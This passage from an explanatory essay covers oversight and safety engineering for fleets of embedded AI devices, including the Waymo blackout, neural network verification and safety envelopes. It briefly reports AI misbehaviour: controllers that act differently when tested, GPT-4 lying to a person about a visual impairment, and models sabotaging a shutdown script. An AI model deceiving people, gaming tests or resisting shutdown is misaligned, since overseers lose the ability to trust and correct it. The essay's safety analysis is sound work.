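Shadow mode could provide such an input too. During the hotel's shadow trial, the controller's commands often disagree with the valve's position, but they should mostly match once the controller is in charge. There is no evidence that the hotel controller behaves differently because of this. But if engineers repeatedly selected controllers by their results in shadow mode, they could end up with one that does.

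Testing at random times removes timing as a clue, but a controller can still pass by luck. One that misbehaves in a random tenth of all hours would pass a one-hour test 90% of the time, ten independent tests 35% of the time, and thirty tests 4% of the time. Continuous measurement during normal use is better, and it resembles the fix that finally worked for Ofria.

People have also used embedded controllers to deceive deliberately. Leike and colleagues cite the scandal over diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. People at the manufacturers intended the deception, and the controller only had to recognize the test conditions. An outsider who tampers with training could plant a similar trigger.

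### Devices with language models

All of this assumes embedded models remain narrow, but manufacturers can now add general language models to devices. The bearing model that Zou and colleagues described in 2026 is already built around one. The hotel's gateway computer has 15 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed language model with several billion parameters. A factory might also give its inspection camera a vision-language model, which responds in text to images and text, so that the camera could explain why it rejected a lighter.

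A language model has the representation of people that the narrow devices lack, because it learns from text in which people inspect, test and mislead one another. Ngo and colleagues describe early signs of this in GPT-4, now an old model. It correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about systems like itself. In another test, an early version needed a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. It reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, and told the person it had a visual impairment.

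In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Those models could run commands on the computer that hosted the script, which a valve controller can't do.

A language model does not create all these problems by itself. Zou and colleagues' model still takes in vibration readings and machine data and outputs a fault type, and its training still rewards correct diagnoses. It has no way to press a button or write to the maintenance planner. Each further capability adds some of the missing conditions:

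| Added capability | Condition it supplies | Problem it makes more plausible |
|---|---|---|
| General training on text and images | Some representation of people, tests and switches | Recognizing a test and behaving differently in it |
| Written reports or conversations with staff | Many ways to change what people believe | Deception |
| Memory that lasts for days | Knowledge of past inspections and their results | Deception that continues across inspections |
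| Open-ended instructions, carried out over many steps | A longer-term goal and planning | All three problems |
| Permission to change settings, accounts or software | Actions that gain access or prevent shutdown | Power-seeking and shutdown resistance |

Thorstad sees reason for optimism because language models also understand what people want. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, GPT-4o refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. A model like this may be less likely than a simple controller to exploit an obvious gap in its instructions. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a long task, and the models in Palisade's tests presumably understood the instruction to allow shutdown. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

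The same language model can therefore pose very different risks in different devices. If a model in an inspection camera only writes a sentence about each rejected lighter, it might give a false explanation, but it has little opportunity to carry out a plan. The risk is much greater if it also remembers past inspections, can email staff and has administrator access to the factory's network. The camera doesn't need any of these abilities to explain its decisions.

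## Human oversight of a million devices

A device that can't deceive anyone still makes mistakes, and people have to find them. Oversight can fail because a device's or model's work is too hard for people to judge, or because there is too much of it. Research on large general-purpose models mostly addresses difficulty, since even an expert may struggle to check a long proof or a very large program. With narrow models, the problem is mostly volume. A factory worker can see whether a lighter is cracked, and a guest can tell that a hotel room is too hot, but nobody can look at every lighter or visit every room.

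Some narrow judgements are difficult too. Most people can't tell a bearing's condition from its vibration, and even a specialist may not know whether it will last another month. But that question has a definite answer, and a plant that keeps good repair records can often find it by waiting or by inspecting the bearing.

### Staffing for ordinary days and bad ones

Suppose a company runs a million devices. Each one raises an alert once per 1,000 hours, and a person needs five minutes to deal with it. The number of people busy at any moment is

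$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}\times\frac{5}{60}\approx 83$$

Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about 350 employees working 40 hours each, or roughly one for every 2,900 devices. Many companies could afford to employ that many people.

Alerts don't arrive evenly, so the company needs some spare staff. Under the standard queueing model, in which alerts arrive at random, the average alert would wait about seven minutes with 84 people on duty and about 16 seconds with 90.

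That slack doesn't help when many devices have the same problem at once. If a heatwave or a power cut multiplies the alerts by 20, the company needs about 1,667 people to keep up. If it has 90 and the event lasts an hour, they handle 1,080 of the 20,000 alerts, which leaves 18,920 waiting. When alerts return to their normal rate, the staff can clear only 80 more per hour than arrive, so the backlog lasts almost ten days. In practice they would discard most of these alerts, because an alert about a hot room is useless a week later.

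### False alarms and overloaded operators

Most alerts may also be false. Suppose 100 of the million devices are faulty, and an automatic detector catches 99% of faulty devices but also flags 1% of healthy ones. The detector would raise 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 840 hours, or eight and a half hours for every fault found. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time, so reviewers learn to stop checking.

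A second test with the same error rates would leave 98 true alerts and about 100 false ones if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. But two tests that rely on the same dirty lens would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm systems, treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator and about twelve as the most one person can manage on average. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. In the example above, 1,000 alerts an hour shared among 83 people come to twelve each, which is the limit. At the acceptable rate, the company would need 167 people. During the twentyfold surge, each of the 83 would face 40 alerts every ten minutes.

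The standard is for operators who also run a plant, so people who only answer simple questions could probably handle more. Still, overload can have severe consequences. In the eleven minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that there were too many alarms and that they were poorly prioritized.

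Hospitals provide evidence of the effects of frequent false alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no action from staff. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal, and one of the common causes it listed was that staff had become desensitized to alarms. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher.

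### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting about 130,000 customers according to Smart Cities Dive. Many traffic lights went dark while Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had hundreds of cars in the area. Waymo's cars use far larger models than an inspection camera, but the company oversees them in a similar way. Each car makes its own decisions and can request help from a person in uncertain cases.

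Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits at the intersection for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But requests for confirmation rose sharply, replies fell behind, and some cars remained stopped at intersections.

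The company gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026). The city replied two weeks later with its own records, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
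| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car removed is still on hold with Waymo |
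| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Its summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops rather than cars.

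Nobody knows how many of the stops came from the backlog. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic and congestion from the power cut. The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so slow confirmations probably don't explain that case. But the city received 42 separate reports about driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, and it thinks many more incidents went unrecorded because its staff were busy.

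The phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The people who most needed to override a car therefore had to wait too. The city describes a smaller failure of the same line in June 2025, when it took five calls and a text from the mayor to get Waymo to act.

A shortage of people may not be the whole explanation. In a February 2026 letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo wrote that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for over 3,000 cars, and that an average request took seconds. Even at a minute per reply, they could send 4,200 replies an hour. The cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals that whole day and asked for confirmation at only some. However, the agents also served other cities, each could answer only the types of request they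 had trained for, and Waymo has not published the number of requests.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that the industry often has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause delays to spiral. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. If agents answer a car at the back of a jam first, it still can't move, and it may need help again later. Waymo has since told the city that it has introduced a form of triage.

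### Letting the cars decide more for themselves

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there cross dark intersections "more decisively." In such an outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," according to a Waymo product director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

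People are still involved, but one person now makes a single decision for a region, where agents used to make hundreds of decisions about individual cars. This is a much better use of human attention, because the cars' requests all concerned the same power cut. But a wrong decision affects every car in the region.

The change's effect on street safety depends on how often the agents used to stop a car from doing something dangerous. If they nearly always told it to go ahead, the checks mostly added delay. If they caught a serious mistake once in every 1,000 crossings, removing the checks would have meant about seven such mistakes on the day of the blackout. Waymo has not published how often its agents caught these mistakes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all of them refused to disclose even how often their cars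 receive help.

Remote agents make mistakes too. The same report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this car evidently didn't reject the agent's.

A blackout also creates situations where a person's judgment would be useful. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections that day. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). There is no evidence that the blackout remedy caused this problem, but a car that misreads an officer is poorly suited to cross a dark intersection without a person checking its decision.

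Smith's broader criticism is that Waymo seems to treat each car as independent when it is part of a larger system. It is careful for one car to wait two minutes at a dark intersection, but hundreds doing so at once can block ambulances, and no test of a single car would reveal this. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) something similar, calling the event an "operational management failure" and not, apparently, a fault in the cars' software. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that the companies could handle an earthquake, which could also cut the wireless links and leave the agents unable to help. Waymo's letter says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection, but hundreds might have to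 do so at once on damaged streets.

Another remedy is to run fewer devices when the people overseeing them are busy. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey's office that it monitors the workload of its remote staff and can make fewer cars available. Waymo similarly reduced its fleet before a storm and then paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got stuck on flooded streets, though that few are much easier to retrieve than 63.

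This works for taxis because people can usually travel some other way. A company can't withdraw a third of its cooling controllers during a heatwave unless something simpler can take over.

The city reasonably wants emergency plans to scale with the size of the fleet, but its planners need data. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo refused at a January hearing to say how many cars had stalled, calling the figure a trade secret. The company released the number of stops three weeks later, but the city still doesn't have the location or duration of each one.

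### What a large fleet makes easier

Scale also has a major advantage, which is that a large fleet gathers evidence quickly. Suppose each hour of use carries the same small probability of failure $p$, independently of every other hour. The probability of no failures in $n$ hours is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ device-hours without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. If a million devices each run for one hour without a failure, the limit is three failures per million hours. A single device would have to run for 114 years to provide the same evidence. One failure only raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the estimate is still useful.

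The same calculation works for miles. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. If a certain type of accident doesn't happen for a week, its rate is probably below one per 1.3 million miles.

The weak point is the assumption that each device provides independent evidence. Running a million cooling controllers for an hour on a mild afternoon provides a lot of evidence about how they behave in mild weather but none about how they behave in a heatwave. The controllers may also share a flaw that certain conditions would trigger in all of them at once, in which case the number of devices is a poor measure of the risk.

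The more than 7,000 crossings during the blackout are good evidence of how a Waymo car handles a dark signal, but they are only one observation of how the whole service handles a large blackout, and the result was bad. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages. Even if there had been ten such outages without a backlog, the probability of a backlog in the next one could still have been as high as 26%. That limit applies only to outages of a similar size, and this one was larger.

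The formula also counts only the failures that people notice. A camera that passes a cracked lighter doesn't record a failure, so a fleet of such cameras could report a million hours without a failure while cracked lighters reach customers.

### Sampling, automatic monitoring and staged release

To find unnoticed mistakes, reviewers have to check some decisions that nobody has questioned. The number they need to check doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.1%, whether the fleet made a million decisions or a billion. At a minute per decision, this takes 50 hours.

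Even an error rate of 0.1% still allows up to a million mistakes a day if a million cameras each inspect 1,000 parts. Random sampling can also miss small groups of faulty devices. If 100 devices in a million are faulty, a random sample of 3,000 has only about a one in four chance of including any of them. Reviewers can improve their chances by taking extra samples from new sites, recently updated devices and decisions close to the confidence threshold, while keeping a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

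Sampling only the cases in which a device asked for help is not enough. Tesla told Markey's office that it audits random samples of help requests to its remote operators. These audits check the operators' work, but they miss any mistake a car made confidently, without asking for help. Similarly, the CoinRun agent usually ran past the coin before it asked for help.

Automatic monitoring can cover every device because it looks for unusual patterns instead of judging each decision. For example, a monitor could flag the camera that passed every lighter after the factory changed its lamps by noticing a long run without a rejection. If one lighter in 200 is faulty, a working camera will go 1,000 lighters without a rejection about 0.7% of the time. An alarm at that point would be useful for one camera, but it would produce more than 6,000 false alarms across a fleet of a million. If the monitor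 waits for 3,000 lighters without a rejection, the expected number of false alarms across the fleet falls to about 0.3. At one lighter per second, the extra wait is just over half an hour.

A monitor that works well on one device may need a much stricter threshold in a large fleet, which is practical if data arrive quickly. It would still miss a camera that rejects the right number of lighters but the wrong ones, so it can't replace sampling.

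Monitoring also helps with surges if it groups alerts that share a cause. When 20,000 devices report the same power cut, staff need one message about it and a list of the devices. Waymo's new alert for sudden increases in requests does part of this.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The company installs the update on a few devices, checks the results, and continues only if they are good. Suppose an update contains a fault that causes one failure per 10,000 hours of use:

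| Devices updated | Hours of use in one day | Highest likely failure rate if nothing fails | Expected failures from this fault |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2,400 | 1 in 800 hours | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 240,000 | 1 in 80,000 hours | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 million | 1 in 8 million hours | 2,400 |

The first stage would catch an update that breaks devices immediately, but it would probably miss this fault. The second stage would reveal the fault within a day, and 99% of the fleet would never receive the faulty update. The company needs a way to restore the old version, and the early devices should cover different sites, climates and hardware. Some faults take longer to appear. For example, a cooling controller update released in March may look fine until summer, no matter how many devices run it.

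Checks need to continue after the last stage. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a fix that was supposed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation. The fleet had grown and driven for almost a year since the fix, so the count alone doesn't establish that the rate stayed the same. A better measure would be violations per stopped bus encountered.

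Staged release also can't reveal a problem that appears only when most of the fleet has the update. If Waymo had tried its confirmation checks on 1% of its cars during a blackout, agents would have had to answer about eight cars in the affected area, and the checks would have seemed a sensible precaution.

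## Proofs, hard limits and safe stopping

Testing a fleet gives an estimate of how often its devices fail. With a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove that every input in a stated range produces an output within another stated range, which is called neural network verification. The proof covers inputs that nobody has tested, including some that a million devices might not encounter in a year.

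### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(2x-1)-\text{ReLU}(x),\qquad 0\le x\le 1$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.2. The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The second's does too, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove the limit. Interval bounds treat the two ReLUs as unrelated, so they allow $y$ to reach 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

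We can find the exact range of $y$ by treating two cases separately. When $x$ is at most 0.5, the first ReLU outputs zero and $y=-x$, which falls from 0 to −0.5. When $x$ is at least 0.5, both ReLUs are active and $y=(2x-1)-x=x-1$, which rises from −0.5 to 0. So $y$ always lies between −0.5 and 0, and the limit holds.

This took only two cases, because the second ReLU's input is never negative. Each further ReLU that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Most of those cases may be impossible, but ruling them out takes work.

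Another option is to cut the input range into slices. With ten equal slices, simple interval bounds put $y$ between −0.6 and 0.1, which is enough to prove the limit. But the hotel's valve controller has 21 inputs, and ten slices of each would make $10^{21}$ combinations, even without counting its memory of the last twenty steps.

The best current tools use branch and bound. They bound each output in terms of the inputs, then split a case into smaller ones only if its bounds are too loose to settle the question. This avoids most of the work on easy questions, but hard ones can still take exponentially long.

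### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

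These are some of its results:

| Network's job | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
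| Recognizing traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images with a large, older network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance questions show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first posed them, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

People chose the questions for a competition with time limits, and some of them filtered the questions for difficulty, so the 94% figure does not mean that tools can verify 94% of what a factory might ask. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some questions about the 138-million-parameter network involve changing only one pixel of an image, while the much smaller transformers contain operations that are harder to bound.

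Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to verify. In a separate test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about such networks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although one unfinished tool with a bug accounted for most of these cases. On the small transformers, a tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the winner reported 123. The lower-ranked tool may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark contains few known counterexamples, so it is bad at exposing false proofs. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that can be checked separately.

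Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. Quantization changes a network further, so a proof about the original may not hold for the compressed version on the device. The competition's new file format lets one question refer to several networks, which could help engineers prove that a compressed model stays close to the original.

### Useful properties for a camera and a bearing model

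The life-prediction networks in the table are similar to the bearing model. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied three kinds of property to check. Small errors in the readings should not change the prediction too much, certain changes in the readings should move it in the expected direction, and readings within given ranges should produce a prediction within a given range. Seven tools settled all 62 properties, and 17 were false. Those failures are useful because each comes with an exact set of readings that violate the property, which an engineer can examine.

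None of these properties guarantees a correct prediction, though. A model can respond smoothly to its readings and still be wrong about how long a part will last.

The camera is harder to specify, because nobody has a formula for every possible image of a cracked lighter. Engineers usually check whether small changes to a particular photograph could change its label. The camera that judges lighters by brightness could provably pass this test for most photographs while still using the wrong cue, since tiny changes to the pixels barely affect the average brightness. The current challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include scale and the limited range of properties that people can express.

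### Proofs about a controller and its machine

A valve controller needs a different kind of proof because each command changes the readings that follow. Closed-loop verification starts with a set of possible states, such as every room temperature between 20 and 26 degrees. It calculates all the commands the controller might give, uses a model of the machine to find all the states that could follow, and repeats these steps from the new states. The proof succeeds if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

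The tools represent the sets with simple shapes such as boxes, which include some states that can't occur. This excess can grow with every step until the box overlaps an unsafe state that the real machine would never reach. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean the controller is unsafe.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new method on 12 standard problems of 10 to 50 steps each. Four of the specifications were false. The method certified six of the other eight, taking from half a second for a cruise controller to about 14 minutes for a navigation task. Neither it nor the five other methods could certify the remaining two, a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four. At the hotel's rate of one step every five minutes, 50 steps would cover just over four hours.

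Some proofs cover all future time. If every state that can follow from a safe set is also in that set, a system that starts there can never leave. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 questions of roughly this kind, for systems with two to six state variables, proving the property in six cases and refuting it in the other six.

All of these proofs depend on the model of the machine. The hotel's first simulator had the link between valve and energy backwards on more than half the units checked, so a closed-loop proof about energy could have been valid in the simulator but false in the building.

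When a controller fails verification, retraining it may fix one problem and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead changes the controller's action only in selected regions of its input space. The method works backwards from a failure to find a point where a different action can still prevent it. It repaired controllers in three simulated tasks, including cruise control. The controllers were small logic circuits, which suit embedded chips and allow exact local repairs.

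### Claude's proofs for ordinary software

AI has made some of this work much easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 questions with no incorrect answers.

Claude has also written proofs about conventional software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. Earlier work of this kind could take years, and the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

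These proofs concern code that programmers can read, such as code that must never access the wrong part of memory. They don't show what a trained network will do with an unusual temperature reading. But every learned controller runs inside ordinary code that reads its sensors, limits its commands and determines when to switch it off. Proving this code correct is now much more practical, and may be more useful than proving something about the network, because the code can enforce a limit even when the network is wrong.

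### The hotel's safety envelope

A safety envelope is a set of fixed limits that every command must pass before it reaches the machine. At the hotel, the first one restricts how far the valve can move in a single command. If $a_t$ is the network's output and $\bar a_{t-1}$ is the last command carried out, the new command is

$$\bar a_t=\text{clip}\big(\bar a_{t-1}+\text{clip}(a_t-\bar a_{t-1},\,-10,\,10),\;0,\;100\big)$$

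where clip replaces a number outside the stated limits with the nearest limit. If the valve is at 40% and the network outputs 95%, the inner clip cuts the difference from 55 points to 10, and the command becomes 50%.

This works because the inner clip allows a change of at most 10 points, and the outer clip can't make that change larger. The outer clip only moves a value back into the range from 0 to 100, where the previous command already was. This proof holds for a network of any size, as long as its output is a number. In many programming languages, clipping an invalid value returns the same invalid value, a mistake that a proof about the code would catch.

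Ali and colleagues then apply several more checks, none of which has any learned part:

1. A timing rule holds the valve for three cycles and ignores changes of less than 2%, so that it doesn't move constantly.
2. The learned controller can become active only after at least five hours in shadow mode with a predicted violation rate below 40%, unless an operator activates it.
3. A separate register must list the unit as live before any command can reach the building's management system.
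4. If the measured violation rate reaches 60%, the unit automatically returns to shadow mode, and rule-based control runs the valve.

The gap between 40% and 60% helps prevent the system from switching back and forth, as it could if performance hovered near a single threshold. But 60% is a lenient threshold. In the earlier simulated test on one unit, the historical controls violated the comfort limits 57.4% of the time. If the two rates count violations in the same way, a learned controller could do slightly worse than that and remain in use.

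The two separate gates have already proved useful. During development, 78 of 104 units reported being active while another part of the software was still withholding their commands. Tests caught the mismatch before it reached production. No learned command has yet reached a valve, so nobody has seen the automatic switch work in a live building.

### Shields and barrier functions

The hotel's rate limit depends only on the commands. A limit that keeps a machine away from danger must also depend on the machine's state, such as its speed or temperature.

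A warehouse cart that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second. If it is 1.5 metres from a wall at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Kresse and colleagues call the set of such states the losing set. A check that looked only a tenth of a second ahead would find no collision and let the cart continue.

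A shield checks each proposed action $a$ in the current state $s$ and replaces it if it could lead into the losing set $L$:

$$a_{\text{used}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \text{Next}(s,a)\cap L=\varnothing\\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{Next}(s,a)$ contains every state that could follow, and $a_{\text{safe}}$ is a fallback action such as braking. $L$ is hard to find. Kresse and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute it exactly for every system in a broad class that combines continuous motion with discrete switches. Designers can use a cautious estimate, but this will make the shield block some safe actions too.

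A barrier function $h$ measures the remaining safety margin instead, and is negative in the states to avoid. For the cart, it can be the distance $d$ to the wall minus the stopping distance, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking rate:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The controller must then keep the margin from shrinking too fast:

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it there. Suppose the cart is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, so $h=2$, and $\alpha=0.1$. After a tenth of a second at constant speed, $h$ is 1.8, the minimum allowed. Another tenth of a second at that speed would bring it to 1.6, but the minimum is now 1.62, so the cart has to slow down slightly. Full braking leaves $h$ unchanged, so a permitted command always exists.

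In practice, a safety filter picks the permitted command $u$ closest to the network's output $u_{\text{net}}$:

$$u_{\text{used}}=\arg\min_u\,(u-u_{\text{net}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(x_t,u))\ge(1-\alpha)h(x_t)$$

where $f$ is a model that predicts the next state. The filter usually leaves the network alone and steps in gradually near the wall, while a simple shield may brake suddenly. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, include both methods among the ways to keep a robot's actions within bounds.

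### Designing what happens after a stop

A simple controller doesn't resist being switched off, but the machine it was controlling can still be dangerous afterwards. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. For example, a robot arm might be holding a heavy part above a walkway. Designers therefore need to choose an exit state for each machine and a way to reach it.

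| Device | Danger if the AI simply stops | Possible exit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Lighters pass without inspection | Stop the line or send lighters to a person |
| Bearing model | Silence looks the same as healthy bearings | Alert staff and return to scheduled maintenance |
| Valve controller | The valve stays shut while a medicine store heats up | Use rule-based control, or a preset opening if that fails |
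| Robot arm | A part falls or stays above a walkway | Put the part down, then remove power |

The right way for a device to stop depends on where it is. A cooling valve in a hotel lobby could safely hold its position for an hour, while the same valve in a medicine store might need to open. During the San Francisco blackout, standing still was the wrong way to stop for some Waymo cars because they blocked ambulances and fire engines.

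Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing industrial standards and valve fail positions may already define exits, but engineers need to check that they cover every situation. A loss of permission differs from a fault. Suppose a hotel closes a floor for repairs and tells the controller to leave that floor's valves alone. The controller may be working perfectly and its next command may be harmless, but it no longer has permission to send that command.

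Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. If a ten-second cycle contains a dangerous half-second, one random stop has a 5% chance of hitting it, and there is about a 5% chance that sixty such stops would all miss it. Engineers should also test moments they suspect are dangerous, such as when an arm lets go of a part.

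A delayed stop command also increases the stopping distance. If the command arrives half a second late, a cart moving at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre before it starts braking and needs 3 metres in total to stop.

### How a correct limit can fail

A limit can work as its designers specified and still be the wrong limit. The rate limit on the hotel's valve means it needs at least 50 minutes to close from fully open, which protects the equipment in ordinary use. If a cooling pipe burst, the same limit would keep water flowing, so the building needs a separate emergency shut-off that bypasses it. The limit also allows the controller to shut the valve in a hot room, as long as the valve closes gradually.

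False sensor readings can defeat a limit that depends on the machine's state. Suppose the cart is 1.8 metres from the wall but its sensor reads 3 metres. At 2 metres per second, the filter calculates a margin of 1 metre when the true margin is −0.2 metres. A designer who knows the sensor's largest normal error can subtract it from every reading, but a broken sensor's error may be larger. Feng and colleagues describe attackers who feed false signals to distance sensors and satellite navigation. An independent second sensor helps, especially if it works on a different principle.

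The hotel's temperature forecaster has some protection because it learns from every reading. Its software rejects impossible values and limits how far one reading can change the model. After three sudden jumps of 3.3 to 5.1 degrees in the data, its forecasts settled within one to nine cycles. These checks help much less when a sensor always reads two degrees too high, because each reading looks plausible.

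Limits proved for one device may also fail to protect a system of many. If 100,000 coolers can each raise their power use by 0.1 kilowatts per cycle, together they can add 10 megawatts of demand to a power grid in one cycle without any of them breaking its limit. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety is a property of a whole system and never of a single component. A proof about one network applies to every identical copy, which saves a great deal of testing, but it doesn't cover how the copies affect one another.

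### Standards and legal duties

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, requires designers to identify hazards and assign each safety function a required level of reliability. At the third of its four levels, a function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the $3/n$ limit from fleet testing, showing this by use alone would take about 30 million device-hours without such a failure. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the software.

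ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 directly addresses functional safety and AI, but it is a technical report that gives guidance, not requirements. It covers learned components that perform a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI. The conventional functions are usually easier to justify, because they meet the safety requirement with a fixed limit that holds even when the network is wrong.

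Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing robot safety frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled environments, not machines that make decisions in changing ones. A frozen network is usually deterministic, since the same input gives the same output. The harder problem is that nobody can list its output for every input, and a changing environment produces more untested inputs.

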